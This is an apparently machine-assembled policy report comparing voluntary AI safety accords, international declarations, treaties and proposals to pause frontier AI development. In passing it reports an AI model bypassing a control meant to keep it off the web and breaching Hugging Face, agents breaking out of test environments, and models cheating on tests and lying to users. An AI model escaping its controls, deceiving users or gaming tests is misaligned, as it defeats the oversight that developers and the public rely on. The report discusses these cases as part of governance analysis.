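The companies will also meet regularly to update safety standards. At the end of the text, the signers acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and say they will carry them out either way.

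The design resembles the system of financial controls at listed American companies. Managers keep controls over the accounts, internal auditors check them, an outside firm gives an opinion, and an independent audit committee of the board oversees all of it. But Congress made much of that system compulsory in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Auditors work to published standards, a public board inspects the auditors, the company files the audit opinion publicly, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison.

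Zuckerberg's draft accord copies the layers but not the oversight and enforcement behind them. It sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments or withdraws. Audits go to the company's own board, no government agency receives them or reviews the controls, and companies don't have to publish anything. The accord also doesn't name a level of risk at which training or release must stop, so on that point it is weaker than the commitments Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had already made in Seoul.

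Several of the practices were not new to the signers, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. She also reports that OpenAI disclosed in August that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web. That mechanism was exactly the kind of control described in the first layer, so having such controls may not be enough. The outside auditor and the board committee matter more, because they might discover a weak control before a model bypasses it and might hear warnings that managers would rather not pass on. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns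 day of accelerating ambition*.

The signers disagreed about what they had signed. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Zuckerberg stressed the need to convince the public that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei, who wants frontier development to slow down, called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu takes to mean that he considered the job done. Most arguments about voluntary accords concern the difference between Amodei's view and Sacks's. The accord's gaps are forgivable if it is a first step, but permanent if Washington is using it as a substitute for legislation.

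### Deadlines and auditors

The government's role grew after the signing. The accord set no deadlines, but on December 3 the Super Intelligence Force agreed on some with the companies. Each company is to hire an auditor, form its internal team and announce a plan for its technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitment on board committees is softer, since companies "will aim to" have them meet by the same date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

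The schedule is quick, perhaps too quick for the auditors to contribute much at first. An auditor hired on New Year's Eve would have a month before the board met, and the standards it is supposed to test against might not exist until the same day. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The first board reviews may therefore consist mostly of the company describing its own plans.

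Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, sees a larger gap. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, limit the review to a narrow scope and show customers a favorable report. Another could pay for a thorough review, and both would have kept the same promise. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and a second body to check the auditors' work. Her company sells this kind of service, so she has an interest in strict standards that would favor accredited firms. But financial auditing developed the same rules for the same reasons, and it's hard to see how an outsider could rely on an AI audit without them.

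Some existing standards offer a starting point. In 2025 the startup AIUC released one for auditing AI systems, and the American accountants' professional body now offers it alongside its own security examinations, with technical retests every quarter. These standards were designed mainly for companies that buy and deploy AI agents. Methods for testing whether a frontier model conceals its abilities from its developer are much less settled.

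### How well companies have kept their word

The best evidence concerns the 2023 promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies, giving credit only for what each had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The seven original signers averaged 69%, while the eight companies that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45%.

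The scores were lowest on security. The average for the promise to protect model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. This promise is among the most important because anyone who steals the weights has the whole model and can remove its safeguards.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no public evidence that a company had acted, so a company that scored zero may still have done something. Firms have a decent reason to keep quiet about how they guard their most valuable files. Some of the later signers also build few or no frontier models, so parts of the text hardly applied to them. I would not read 53% as meaning that companies broke half their promises. But outsiders cannot tell a company with excellent secret security from one with none, so a security promise they cannot check does little to reassure them.

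The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework was easier to check. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published one by March 2025, a month after the deadline. That is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty, and the 12 included most of the leading American developers.

The frameworks themselves were thin. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded all 12 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. SaferAI's criteria are stricter than anything the companies agreed to in Seoul, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. But companies also generally failed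 to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. This gap, one of the most common, is harder to excuse because without those thresholds nobody can tell when the promise to stop applies.

Some companies have since loosened the promise. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to hold back training unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, arguing that stopping alone would not help if competitors continued. Both explanations are reasonable from the company's point of view, but they suggest that a voluntary promise to stop is least reliable in a close race, when it would matter most.

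Smaller disputes have arisen too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took weeks to publish a detailed account of its safety testing. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The commitments were worded loosely enough to support either position, and no one was responsible for deciding between them.

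AI developers seem to have become less open in general. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard led by Stanford researchers, gave developers an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the questions and the mix of companies, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the scores are not evidence that companies are getting better at keeping their promise to report more.

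### Marking their own work

The usual objection to voluntary accords is that firms set their own tests, choose the evaluator and decide who sees the results. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" when the September accord came out. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) quote both in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, along with Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan, who thought the accord balanced regulation against the freedom to innovate, including the freedom to invent better safety methods.

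Defenders of accords reply that a public promise sets a standard that courts and legislators can later use. The argument has some merit, and American law gives courts at least two ways to do so.

One is the law on deception, which the Federal Trade Commission can enforce even against a company that made its claim voluntarily. From 2000 to 2015, American firms could promise to follow European privacy principles under a scheme called Safe Harbor. Joining was voluntary, but the commission brought dozens of cases against firms that claimed to be members in good standing and weren't. Most concerned lapsed certifications, which are easy to prove. An AI company that announced it had hired an independent auditor when it had not would be in similar trouble. One that had promised "robust" controls and merely had mediocre ones would be much harder to catch. So the December deadlines do more for enforcement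 than they seem to, since they turn some vague promises into claims that are plainly true or false. (Whether Ferguson, the commission's chair, would sue companies he has been negotiating with for the Super Intelligence Force is another matter.)

The other route is negligence, where a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Judges and juries can consider what others in the industry do. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tugboat owners supplied radios then, but a federal appeals court held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind what prudence requires. If a frontier model caused serious damage today, the victims' lawyers would want to show the jury the September accord and ask why the developer had not done what its six leading competitors, or its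 own chief executive, called critical. Following the accord would help a defendant but would not guarantee a win.

Legislators have already drawn on companies' voluntary promises. California's 2025 statute on frontier models requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework much like the one companies promised in Seoul, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for one. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. A dozen companies had written frameworks by the time lawmakers acted, so it was difficult for the industry to call the idea unworkable.

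This is the strongest evidence that voluntary commitments can gain legal force, but Meta's response shows that companies may resist when they do. Meta signed up to the Seoul commitments, then refused to sign the EU code in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Fourteen months later, its chief executive drafted an accord with no legal consequences. Companies that expect judges and legislators to use their promises have a strong reason to promise less, or to write "will aim to", so future accords may get weaker as more commitments gain legal force.

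### Declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

States face a similar trade-off between how many join and how much they agree to. The main summit declarations drew wide support, but each from a different group.

| Summit | Who supported the main declaration | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, UK, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No leading AI power |
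| Seoul, South Korea, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, France, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and the UK |
| New Delhi, India, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No leading AI power |

At the 2023 Bletchley summit, American and Chinese officials endorsed a statement that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intentional or not. No treaty could have secured their agreement at the time. The governments did not commit to any specific action on the danger, but the summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain and the United States also announced government institutes to test frontier models. The American institute is now called CAISI.

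The ministers who met in Seoul wanted to go further and work out shared thresholds for severe risks in time for the Paris summit. China sent a delegation but did not sign their statement, and the signatories never agreed on the thresholds. France shifted the focus of its summit to investment, public benefit and the environment, and the Paris declaration said little about catastrophic risk. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

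The United States and Britain, the two governments that refused to sign in Paris, had nearly opposite complaints. Vance thought the general direction too restrictive and warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. A British spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Neither government lost anything by refusing, and they would have given up very little by signing.

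The United States returned to endorse the New Delhi declaration, whose voluntary, non-binding initiatives mostly concern spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Supporters of soft commitments can argue that only a text this mild could have brought Washington and Beijing back together, and they are probably right. But the declaration describes the danger less plainly than states did in 2023, when the models were far weaker.

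### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly has the widest membership of all, and its AI resolutions are non-binding recommendations. In March 2024, it adopted a US resolution on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development without a vote. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored the text, which calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. In July, the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build up their AI capacity. The United States co-sponsored it, and it also passed by consensus.

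The Assembly then created two standing bodies in an August 2025 resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. They review existing research and write a yearly summary that must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. Their mandate excludes military uses. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss the panel's findings. Its first two sessions are scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules, inspect a laboratory or demand data from a company.

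The UN's AI panel is modelled on its climate panel, whose reports gave negotiators a common set of facts. Shared facts would be useful on AI too, because governments disagree about how dangerous the models are as well as what to do about them. By February 2026, the United States opposed even this, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two. The American delegate called the panel an overreach and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, although the panel has no power to dictate anything. Soft commitments are meant to attract states that would refuse binding ones, but a state may reject soft commitments too because it fears what will follow. In November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, gave such a state more reason for suspicion by calling for a global framework within a year.

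### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have models tested by outside parties "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and a safety group complained that it lacked teeth, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

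The alerts may be the most useful part. If a model escapes its test environment at one company, the others would want to know how before it happens to them, and companies can share such warnings without a law. But the alerts can achieve only so much without the United States, China, Google and Meta, which all stayed out. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, while Microsoft had declined that one but signed in Paris. Companies can choose which of the overlapping accords to sign, and only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have signed both.

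### When declarations become treaties

Non-binding texts between states sometimes lead to binding law. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles on AI in 2019, and the EU's AI Act uses the OECD's revised 2023 definition of an AI system almost word for word. Borrowing a definition is a modest step, but laws that share one are easier to connect later.

Outer space is the favorite example of those who support declarations. In 1963, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles for the exploration of space, including that no nation could claim sovereignty over the Moon. Four years later, states put most of those principles into the Outer Space Treaty, which still binds the United States, Russia and China. The declaration let both superpowers test the wording before they committed to it. It also helped that neither could yet land people on the Moon,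 so claiming territory there would have been of little use. The leading AI powers, by contrast, are being asked to restrain a technology they already have and are making money from, and they have not agreed on what the limits would be.

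## The case for binding treaties

Supporters of binding law want states to turn agreed principles on AI into legal duties, as they did for outer space in the 1960s. So far states have written one general treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, and it is not yet in force. They have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade without opening formal negotiations. The global framework that António Guterres called for in November 2026 could also become a treaty, though he didn't say it had to be one.

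### What a legal duty adds

A treaty binds the state even when its government changes. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day he took office. If a treaty had contained the order's reporting duty, he would normally have had to give formal notice and wait, and the other parties could have used that time to object, bargain or prepare. Presidents can still leave treaties. Trump withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, each after six months' notice, and Congress didn't stop him. A treaty therefore protects against a change of government mainly by making withdrawal slow and public, which is still more than any accord or declaration on AI offers.

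The stronger argument is that a binding treaty may give each state more reason to expect restraint from the others. Suppose two governments would both rather slow down than race, but neither wants to slow down alone. Each gets 3 points if both hold back, 2 if it races while the other holds back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. A government that puts the chance of the other holding back at *p* expects 3*p* points from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. It should therefore hold back only if *p* is above one half. A speech at a summit may not raise *p* that far, but a ratified treaty might if the other government has also passed a statute to carry it out and has to report on what it does.

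The argument depends on those numbers, though. If racing alone is worth 4 points instead of 2, a government expects 1 + 3*p* from racing, which is more than the 3*p* it expects from not racing, however much it trusts the other side. Trust alone then can't prevent racing, so the treaty needs inspections and penalties that make cheating less attractive. A government faces these payoffs if it expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate all the others.

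Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who made the general case for soft commitments, also thought hard law was worth its drawbacks when states had a lot to gain from cheating, because it makes promises more credible. Some of the dangers also cross borders, whatever one country's laws require. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that no state acting alone could contain an AI beyond human control, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

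### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Countries outside Europe can join, and several, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped negotiate it.

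The convention deals with what AI does to people's rights more than with catastrophic risk. These are its main duties:

| Article | What each party must do |
|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Keep AI activities consistent with its human rights obligations, and protect democratic processes and the independence of the courts |
| 8 | Require transparency and oversight suited to the risk, including ways to identify AI-generated content |
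| 14 | Make sure people can get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or shaped, and can complain to an authority |
| 15 | Seek to have people told when they are dealing with a machine |
| 16 | Have AI risks assessed and reduced repeatedly over a system's life, and consider whether to ban some uses |
| 26 | Set up or designate an independent body to oversee compliance |

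Most of these articles set a goal and let each state decide how to meet it. Article 1 allows "legislative, administrative or other measures", so one country might pass a statute while another issues guidance. Only Article 16 deals with stopping uses of AI. It requires each party to assess the need for a "moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that considered a ban and decided against it would have complied.

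### The choice over private companies

Article 3, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. A tax office's fraud-detection software is therefore covered, even if a contractor runs it. For all other private activity, which includes nearly everything OpenAI or Google does, a party must only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It then declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures", a choice the European Commission (2025) spells out in its proposal for the EU to join.

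The clause was a compromise with the United States and a few other governments that wanted the treaty to cover only the public sector. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had always held that the treaty should cover private actors. According to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, by the AI policy campaign group CAIDP, PACE welcomed the finished draft but urged member states to recognize, when ratifying, that the whole convention applies to companies. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argues that the clause's vagueness harms legal certainty, especially because private firms do so much of the development.

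Only three signatories have filed declarations, and their commitments differ widely. Norway will apply all the principles and duties to private actors. The EU will do so through its AI Act, for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union. Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures" without naming any.

The EU's declaration requires little new of companies, since the AI Act already binds them. But it would matter if a later European Parliament wanted to weaken the Act. The EU would then have to meet its treaty duties another way or publicly change its declaration, which the convention allows at any time.

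### What the convention leaves out

Under Article 3(2), a party doesn't have to apply the convention, including its duties on transparency, remedies and oversight, to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. Opinio Juris calls this a blanket exemption and notes that it depends on the purpose of the activity, not on who carries it out. An AI company analyzing intercepted messages for an intelligence agency could therefore fall outside the treaty along with the agency. PACE proposed narrowing the exemption, without success.

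Article 3(4) excludes national defense altogether. The Council of Europe had little choice, since its founding statute of 1949 keeps defense out of its remit.

The third exclusion may matter most for frontier models. The convention doesn't cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), so a company could train a model of any size in its own data center without the treaty applying. The exclusion has an exception for testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Negotiators probably had in mind trials of facial recognition on a public street. But the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of their test environments, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*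 (2026). A lawyer could argue, though no one has yet, that tests carrying this risk fall within the exception.

### Who has signed and who has ratified

The convention needs five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, to consent to be bound. It enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends.

By late October 2026, 21 parties had signed the convention and only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified on May 15, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. Although the EU joined on behalf of its 27 countries, it counts as one party and isn't a member state of the Council of Europe. The convention therefore still needed four more ratifications, including three from member states. Even if all four had arrived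 immediately, the waiting period would have delayed entry into force until February 1, 2027, so the convention is not in force in December 2026.

Fifteen of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay and the United States have also signed, but China, India and Russia have not. The Biden administration signed for the United States on the first day, and the Trump administration has left the signature in place without sending the treaty to the Senate. As a signatory, the United States in principle has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but that purpose is so broad, and the private sector clause so flexible, that it is hard to imagine what would breach that duty.

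Once the convention is in force, each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it has applied the convention to public bodies and companies. The conference can recommend how to interpret the text, hold public hearings, propose amendments and help settle disputes. It can't inspect laboratories or fine governments. A party that dislikes its recommendations can leave on roughly three months' notice, which is short even by arms control standards. The reports will still be useful because campaigners and other governments can use them to compare Ukraine's "appropriate measures" with Norway's full application.

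### Autonomous weapons

The main forum for military AI is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It has general rules and protocols on particular weapons, including a 1995 protocol that bans lasers designed to blind people. In 2014, states began discussing autonomous weapons there, meaning weapons that, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

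Most supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning those whose effects a commander cannot adequately predict and those designed to attack people. For the rest, it recommended limiting the kinds of target, how long and where the weapons operate, and the situations in which they are used, and requiring that a human be able to step in and switch them off. These rules would ban a drone that hunts for soldiers on its own but allow, within limits, a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles.

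Governments that accept two tiers disagree about which weapons belong in the first. Some would ban only weapons that cannot comply with existing humanitarian law, for instance because they can't tell soldiers from civilians. Such weapons are already unlawful to use, so a ban on them would clarify the law but add little restraint. Russia has long argued that existing law makes a treaty unnecessary.

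The CCW works by consensus, so one objection is enough to block a text. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, though its resolutions are not binding, and it has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons by wide margins. The vote was 152 to four in December 2023 and 166 to three a year later. The United States voted for both, then against the 2025 resolution. In October 2026, 163 states supported the latest one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

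The CCW's review conference in Geneva, from November 16 to 20, 2026, was meant to decide what came next. Delegates could draw on a text that negotiators had settled on September 5, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, described the week as a debate over the possible basis of a future instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Guterres asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message, according to Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

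About 100 countries backed negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons (UN News, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026), but Russia blocked the proposal, and talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). The conference agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which draws on reporting by *The Guardian*. Activists blamed the United States as well as Russia.

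ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes two views of the outcome. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass might be half empty. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that states had merely agreed to keep talking for a 14th year. Tegmark's view is more convincing because, although the new mandate gives delegates something to draft, Russia can object in 2028 just as it did in 2026.

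The majority that wants to restrain autonomous weapons could take the negotiations to the General Assembly, which can open treaty talks by vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Russia could not block the text there, as it can in the current forum, but it could refuse to join the treaty, as every nuclear-armed state has done with the 2017 ban.

### The Secretary-General's call

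Two days after the Geneva talks broke up, Guterres was in Bridgetown for a special summit on AI safety held by the UN and the Barbadian government. He called on UN members to start work on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that lack the expertise to implement these measures. He wanted the framework within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported, and wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses.

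The next day he repeated the call at the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a framework for AI in general with "credible and independent oversight". For autonomous weapons, by contrast, he asked for a "legally binding instrument". The framework could be a treaty or just another declaration that sets up a new office. Perhaps he left this open to keep more governments involved.

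The most supportive responses came from leaders with few frontier developers to regulate. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. She would make this a condition of sale. Emmanuel Macron said by video that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call to enter markets. He said 18 heads of state and government had signed it, up from six countries at its launch two weeks earlier. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, conceded that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but wanted it to spread faster in poorer countries.

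China's envoy to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology worldwide. In the same speech, he warned against stretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026). The warning sounds like a complaint about American limits on chip exports, and it suggests what Beijing would ask for in return.

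Michael Kratsios set out the American position before Guterres spoke, telling the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports. Two days after the Bridgetown summit, a General Assembly committee voted on a Russian draft affirming the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States, Britain and the EU all objected. The EU said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks there had begun, so the 57 votes don't measure opposition to AI rules as such. But the Assembly passed its 2024 AI resolutions without a vote, and a framework by November 2027 would need far more agreement than this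 draft received.

Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026. His successor will have to decide whether to spend their first year in office working toward a deadline they did not set.

### Slow, and full of exemptions

The Council of Europe convention has been open for signature for 27 months and has one ratification. In that time, the leading AI companies have replaced their best models several times. A treaty started today and moving at the same pace would bind nobody before 2029 or 2030.

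Governments can conclude treaties much faster when they are frightened. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union took days to tell its neighbors. States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September. It entered into force in October, six months after the explosion, partly because only three states had to consent. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also allows negotiators to agree to apply a treaty provisionally while ratification goes on. A treaty requiring governments to warn each other when an AI model escapes or attacks outside systems could plausibly move as quickly as the nuclear convention. A cap on training probably couldn't, because governments would have to give up something they want rather than just report accidents.

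The complaint about exemptions is harder to answer. The Council of Europe's text leaves out defense, national security and most research, where governments would be most tempted to take risks with a powerful model. Defenders correctly point out that other international law still applies there and that the autonomous weapons talks are meant to fill part of the gap. After Geneva, that part will stay open until at least 2028. A weapons treaty also would not cover an unreleased general-purpose model in a company's data center, so states would have to write new law for that.

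### Framework first, protocols later

The usual reply to both complaints is that a first treaty doesn't have to do everything. In the framework-and-protocol design, states begin with a convention that sets out aims, definitions, a regular conference and a duty to report. They later add protocols with specific obligations, each binding only the states that ratify it. A framework on AI might start with shared definitions and incident reports. Later protocols could range from common safety tests to a ban on superintelligence, which some campaigners have already drafted as a treaty.

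The Council of Europe has added a specific ban to a general convention before. It opened a convention on human rights and biomedicine in April 1997, weeks after Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep. Nine months later it opened a protocol banning the cloning of human beings, which took effect in 2001. It could move quickly because the institution and the basic text were already in place when the news broke. However, Britain and Germany, two of Europe's leading countries in biology, never joined either agreement and relied on their own laws.

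A numerical threshold such as 10²⁶ operations will go out of date as training methods improve, so treaty drafters put such figures in an annex that is easier to change than the main text. Shipping law offers a good model. Amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea needed explicit acceptance from two-thirds of the parties, and several sets of amendments never got it. Under the 1974 convention, an amendment to the technical rules takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, so governments that do not reply no longer hold up the rest. An amendment to the AI convention, by contrast, takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a protocol among willing states is the more realistic way to tighten the convention.

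States may stop at the framework. A government can join it, take credit for doing so, and stay out of the later agreements that would constrain it. The United States ratified the UN's climate convention in 1992, the year states adopted it, but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which contained the emission limits.

### A treaty without the leading powers

Frontier AI developers are concentrated in two countries, and either could refuse to join any protocol. American membership of a Council of Europe treaty is conceivable, since the Senate approved the organization's cybercrime convention in 2006, nearly five years after the United States signed it. But that convention mostly required other countries to adopt laws that the United States already had, while an effective AI treaty would restrain American companies first.

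The remaining states have some means of pressure. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals restricted trade with countries outside it. Macron's proposal to make market access depend on the Paris Call's principles would apply similar pressure, and the EU already applies its AI Act to any company that sells there, wherever it trained the model. If the parties to a treaty included the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada, an American developer might find it cheaper to meet the treaty's testing rules than to lose those customers.

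This pressure works best on products. A developer could sell a tested model in Europe while using a more powerful, untested one internally for most of its research, and no trade rule would apply to that internal use. Shutting out American models would also hurt the countries doing it, since their businesses, hospitals and security agencies would lose some of the best tools available. A treaty among the other states could therefore do a fair amount to control the AI systems people buy, but it could limit what the leading companies train only if the United States and China joined.

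## The case for pausing advanced AI development

The Council of Europe's convention excludes most AI research, and the White House accord sets no point at which training must stop. Advocates of a pause want rules that cover research and training. Some would forbid developers to train more capable models for months or even decades. Others, including the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, want a way for all the leading developers to slow down together if necessary.

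### The argument for stopping

People who favor a pause believe AI systems are gaining abilities faster than anyone is learning to control them. There is good evidence for the gain in abilities. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, a newer Claude model managed 12-hour tasks, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems. Anthropic is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. Developers have not reached that point. Fortune (2026) reported that, in OpenAI's September data, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours.

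Control is harder to measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is likely to lag. The paper is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. An automated process sets the billions of weights that determine a model's behavior, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Users still trick models into ignoring their safeguards, and models still cheat on tests and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. MIRI's researchers doubt that companies failing at these problems will solve harder ones in time.

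Engineers usually learn from failures, but an AI system that could permanently disempower humanity might leave nobody able to learn from the mistake. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI could outperform people at every task.

People who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe can still disagree about a pause, because the case for one also depends on how much it would lower that probability and what benefits it would delay. Suppose a catastrophe would do harm *L*, a pause would lower its probability by *r*, and the delay would lose benefits worth *C*, such as earlier cures for disease. The pause is worthwhile if *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80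 million lives in expectation, so even a small *r* could justify a long delay. But *r* could be close to zero if researchers learned little during the pause, or negative if a more reckless developer took the lead.

The risk of losing the lead also explains why most advocates want a collective halt. Anthropic argues that a lab could pause alone immediately, but that this would mainly change who was in front. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would take perhaps a couple of years. Each developer would like everyone to slow down but fears being the only one to do it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma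 in game theory.

### From a six-month pause to an open-ended ban

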